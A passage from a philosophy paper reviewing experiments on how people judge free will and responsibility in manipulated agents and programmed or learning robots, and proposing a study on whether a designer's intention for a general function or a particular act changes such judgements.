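*Bypassing* means getting around the way a person normally reasons and forms desires. In the version without bypassing, the tourist drops a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded by the splash. In the other version, the tourist drops a pill containing a drug that makes the businessman want to kill. Only bypassing brought the average below the midpoint of the scale.

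Murray and Lombrozo think this creates a dilemma for manipulation arguments. If the manipulator bypasses the agent's reasoning, the case differs from ordinary determinism, in which people's reasoning still works. If he doesn't, most people don't find it obvious that the agent isn't responsible.

A similar dilemma arises for anyone using these judgements to support the tracing argument. The warehouse engineers did not bypass the robot's reasoning, because it had none until they built it. Wolf's operator, who replaces whatever the android might have worked out for itself, is more like the tourist with the drug. Installing an agent's first goals might be a more thorough kind of bypassing, but these experiments did not test that. The nearest evidence comes from Feltz, who tested all four of Pereboom's cases in 2013, including one in which neuroscientists program Plum from the start. According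 to Murray and Lombrozo, he found significant differences in judgements of free will, responsibility and blame across the cases. He also found that people excused an agent less when the cause was a brain tumour than when it was a deliberate manipulator.

The separate ratings behind the average suggest that people distinguish freedom from causation. With bypassing, readers rated the person who did the killing 2.78 for free will but 4.57 for having caused the death. The causation rating doesn't show that they thought he was the source of the action, because non-human causes such as a startled dog still averaged 3.64 for causing the death in a version of the first experiment where nobody intended anything.

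Murray and Lombrozo also found that the businessman's intentions could lower the score of the tourist who manipulated him, which complicates Phillips and Shaw's explanation. In the experiment where the tourist meant only to provoke the businessman's action, the tourist averaged 4.95 if the businessman meant to kill and 5.43 if the businessman merely foresaw the death. The businessman cannot have controlled the tourist, who acted first. So even when a planner's intention lowers the score of the person he manipulates, the reason need not be that he seems to control that person. Only in the experiments with bypassing was the manipulator's effect on the manipulated person's score clearly stronger than the effect in the other direction.

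Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people respond to how robust the connection is between each person and the outcome. Someone who intends a result will usually find another way to bring it about if the first fails, so the result depends less on what others do. This robustness is close to the stability that Deery and Nahmias use to find the causal source, and it gives their test some support as a description of how people think. But people might then also respond to a back-up plan that nobody used, like Ruth's key to the goods lift.

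### Robots that feel and robots that learn

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall asked students about robots that look, talk and act just like human beings. In the first study, which had 324 participants, some read that the robots learn from their interactions, and others read that programmers had given the robots everything they need to know in advance. A control group read about humans behaving in the same ways, and rated the humans much higher for free will and moral responsibility than the other participants rated the robots.

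Whether the robots had learned made no discernible difference to any of the judgements. This is surprising, given how much Dretske, Räz and Butlin think depends on learning. Nahmias and his co-authors suggest that people may think of all robots as fully programmed, and that a few sentences can't easily change this. The two descriptions also left out what the programmers wanted and who chose the robots' goals, so participants had little reason to connect learning with independence from a designer.

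A second study, with 278 participants, varied whether the robots really feel pain and emotions or only appear to. Participants attributed somewhat more free will to the robots that really feel, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and there was no significant difference in moral responsibility. Nahmias and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Joshua Shepherd that found a difference in both. His participants judged a robot that stole or returned a wallet, and they tended to consider it free and responsible only if they had read that it was conscious.

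In the second study, beliefs about the robots' emotions seemed to explain most of the link between judging them conscious and judging them to have free will. Nahmias and colleagues propose that an agent has free will only if things can matter to it, and that this requires feelings. Self-maintenance theorists similarly hold that an agent needs a stake in what it does, but a bacterium has such a stake and presumably feels nothing.

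The questionnaire asked about the robots' control and blame relative to their programmers, but Nahmias and his co-authors combined these answers with others into overall scores for free will and responsibility. The scores therefore do not show how people would divide control and blame between a robot and its programmers.

### A general function or a particular act

None of these experiments tests whether judgements change when a designer intended a general function instead of a particular act. Phillips and Shaw compared a precise plan that succeeded with a precise plan that went wrong. An engineer who tells a robot to find useful work has a less precise plan, since almost any useful work would fulfil it.

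A suitable experiment could use the airport robot that takes Mrs Hall to gate 12. In half of the stories, the engineer programs the robot to make this specific trip. In the other half, she programs it to do whatever work is most needed, and it works out for itself that Mrs Hall needs a wheelchair. Within each half, some participants read that the engineer wanted Mrs Hall in particular to reach her gate. The rest read that the engineer wanted the robot to be useful and did not mind how. In these versions, if she programs the specific trip, she takes it from the top of a list of useful jobs. In every version, the engineer correctly expects the trip and goes home before it starts, so the versions do not differ in what she foresees or whether she could step in.

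Participants would rate separately whether the robot took Mrs Hall to the gate and whether the engineer did, so that both could score highly. The trip should be harmless, because people who read a story about a killing may be answering a question about blame instead. If people care about the engineer's intention, the robot should score lower whenever she wanted this particular trip, even if its program was general. If they care about how much she specified, the robot should score lower whenever its program named the trip. The experiment would need about 650 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Shaki and Nobi. Repeating it with a human assistant who follows the same instructions would show whether any effect depends on the agent having a designer.

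### What an explained judgement is worth

Experiments like these can show which features of a case people respond to. That is useful because, as Sripada points out, people are often bad at identifying the cause of their own reactions. But the experiments cannot show which features affect whether an action is the agent's own. If readers had blamed the workers less because Phillips and Shaw set their story in the 1950s, nobody would conclude that the decade made the raid any less the workers' doing.

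Explaining why people make a judgement can still weaken its value as evidence. If people deny that a manipulated agent is free because they assume his reasoning is impaired, their judgement is no evidence about a designed agent whose reasoning is sound. Their judgement might instead depend on whether a plan hit its exact target. The workers who raided Shaki and those who raided Nobi did much the same thing, for the same reasons and without knowing of any plan. It is hard to see how the village named in a secret government plan could determine whose act the raid was, so a judgement that depends on it should count for less.

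The same explanation can also be used to argue that the feature is relevant. Ziegler (2017) holds that we judge manipulated agents not responsible because manipulators have set up a plan against them. He treats this plan as a real difference between manipulation and the blind causation of a deterministic world. A defender of the tracing argument could likewise say that the plan makes the act the planner's. She would need a reason for this other than the judgement that manipulated agents are not responsible, since the plan produced that judgement. Strawson's Basic Argument would not supply one because, as Sripada notes, it applies equally to people whom nobody has manipulated.
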